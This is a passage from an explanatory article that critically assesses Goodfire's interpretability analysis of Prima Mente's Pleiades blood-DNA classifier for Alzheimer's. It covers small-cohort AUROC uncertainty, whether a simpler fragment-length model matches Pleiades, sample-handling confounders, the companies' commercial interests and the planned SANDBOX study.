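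In such a small group, one person can noticeably change the result. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that methylation and cell type improve prediction beyond length alone.

The comparison also covers only Goodfire's own versions of the methylation and cell-type measurements. Other groups have published methylation tests for Alzheimer's, and a low score for Goodfire's version does not mean theirs would fail in OPTIMA.

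Goodfire also ran its final model on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The researchers take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. The result does suggest that the model isn't detecting brain disease in general, but a model that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also score about 0.5 on a dataset without that quirk. To show that the model can tell the diseases apart, researchers would have to test it on a group of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients whose blood had been handled the same way.

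### Does the short list behave like Pleiades?

The attribution results in Goodfire's article are fairly good evidence that the Pleiades classifier relies on fragment length. The AUROC of 0.78 is tentative evidence that the short list predicts Alzheimer's. Neither result shows that the short list gives the same predictions as Pleiades for the same people.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about everyone. In this made-up example, each model gives four people a score for Alzheimer's:

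| Person | Diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alzheimer's | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Alzheimer's | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | None | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each model ranks three of the four patient-control pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the correlation between their scores is −0.49. If a score above 0.4 counts as positive, Model A flags persons 1 and 3, and Model B flags persons 2 and 4. Someone who used Model B to explain Model A would therefore be wrong about Model A's result for all four people.

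Goodfire calls its method distillation, which usually means training a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs, but it appears to have fitted the regression to the diagnoses instead. Its text doesn't report how closely the two models' outputs agree, which would be easy to calculate by running both on data from the same people. On the podcast, Balsam claimed only that the regression could "recapitulate a lot of the performance of the original model", which concerns accuracy.

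Even the accuracies are hard to compare. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* compares the simple models' 0.78 and 0.84 with the AUROC of 0.82 reported for Pleiades in the original preprint. The Pleiades figure appears to come from the 81-person cohort, while the others come from OPTIMA. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89 percent "success rate" in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97 percent when Prima Mente added protein markers, but does not define the rate.

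The ranking step is a specific reason to expect disagreement. If a patient's fragments were unusually short in every region, Pleiades could detect this from the fragments, but the ranks would not change. The two models may therefore rely on different aspects of fragment length. A hospital that trusted the short list could use it in place of Pleiades, but not to explain why Pleiades had flagged a particular patient.

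### Disease or sample handling?

Goodfire's researchers caution that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's either because it reflects the disease or because it is correlated with a confounder, a factor that differs between patients and controls for some other reason. Sample handling could be one such factor. If a blood sample stands too long, its white blood cells burst and release long, intact DNA. If a memory clinic left patients' samples standing for hours while a research team processed healthy volunteers' blood at once, fragment lengths would differ between the two groups even if the disease had no effect on them.

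These effects can be large. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, measured how much of the DNA in 219 clinical samples was in short pieces. The median was 91.1 percent in samples processed promptly for this kind of analysis and 82.5 percent in archived ones. Seven extraction kits also gave different fragment sizes from the same pool of plasma.

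Storage could affect the eleven measurements more directly. According to *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy* (2026), repeated freezing and thawing breaks down fragments shorter than 150 letters. The share of fragments below 147 letters appears unusually often among the eleven measurements. If staff had thawed one group's samples more often than the other's, that could have created a difference in this share between the groups.

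Collecting blood in preservative tubes reduces the risk. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* (2025) found that the ratio of long to short DNA rose from 0.02 to 0.11 when blood stood for 48 hours in ordinary EDTA tubes, but found no such contamination in Streck preservative tubes. Markus and colleagues found no significant difference in fragment size between blood processed within an hour and blood kept in preservative tubes for up to 72 hours.

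Goodfire's ranking step also helps, but only against effects that are similar in all regions. In the example with average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters, if a delay adds 12 letters to the first region and none to the others, that region moves from the lowest rank to the highest. A delay could have this uneven effect if enzymes break down DNA faster where white blood cells pack it loosely.

A handling error peculiar to the Oxford study should not carry over to another cohort, so the result in OPTIMA is some evidence against one. But the two cohorts could share a bias, for example if both collected patients' blood in clinics and controls' blood elsewhere. Researchers could check by comparing tube types, delays, storage times and numbers of thaws between patients and controls. They could also test whether the eleven measurements predict any of these variables among the controls alone, where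 Alzheimer's cannot explain a link.

A short DNA fragment looks the same whether it came from a dying brain cell or from freezer storage, so reading the explanation more carefully would not show which was the source. By contrast, specialists could see that the COVID-19 models had used lettering on the X-rays, and the ChromBPNet team recognised the sequences that its laboratory enzyme prefers to cut.

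### Larger studies

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for diagnosis, and Goodfire presents the project on its website as a customer story. The article shares several authors with the original Pleiades preprint. It acknowledges the small samples and describes the work as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger cohorts under way. Outside coverage by Decoding Bio and GEN summarises the companies' results without testing them.

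Prima Mente is also sponsoring SANDBOX, a British study of dementia diagnosis led by Imperial College London. Sussex Partnership announced in January 2026 that it had opened as a site (*Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Sussex*), and NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page gives September 2026 as the start date for its site. The study will run for three years and combine blood markers with digital memory tests, according to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*. That summary mentions epigenetic markers, which include methylation, but does not mention fragment length, so it is unclear whether SANDBOX will test the eleven measurements.

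Its design would suit such a test. Memory clinics will take blood from people referred for assessment, so staff will often handle a sample before anyone knows whether that person has Alzheimer's. If every clinic follows the same procedure, delays and thaws should be about equally common in samples from people with and without the disease. A difference in fragment length between the two groups would then be much harder to attribute to sample handling.
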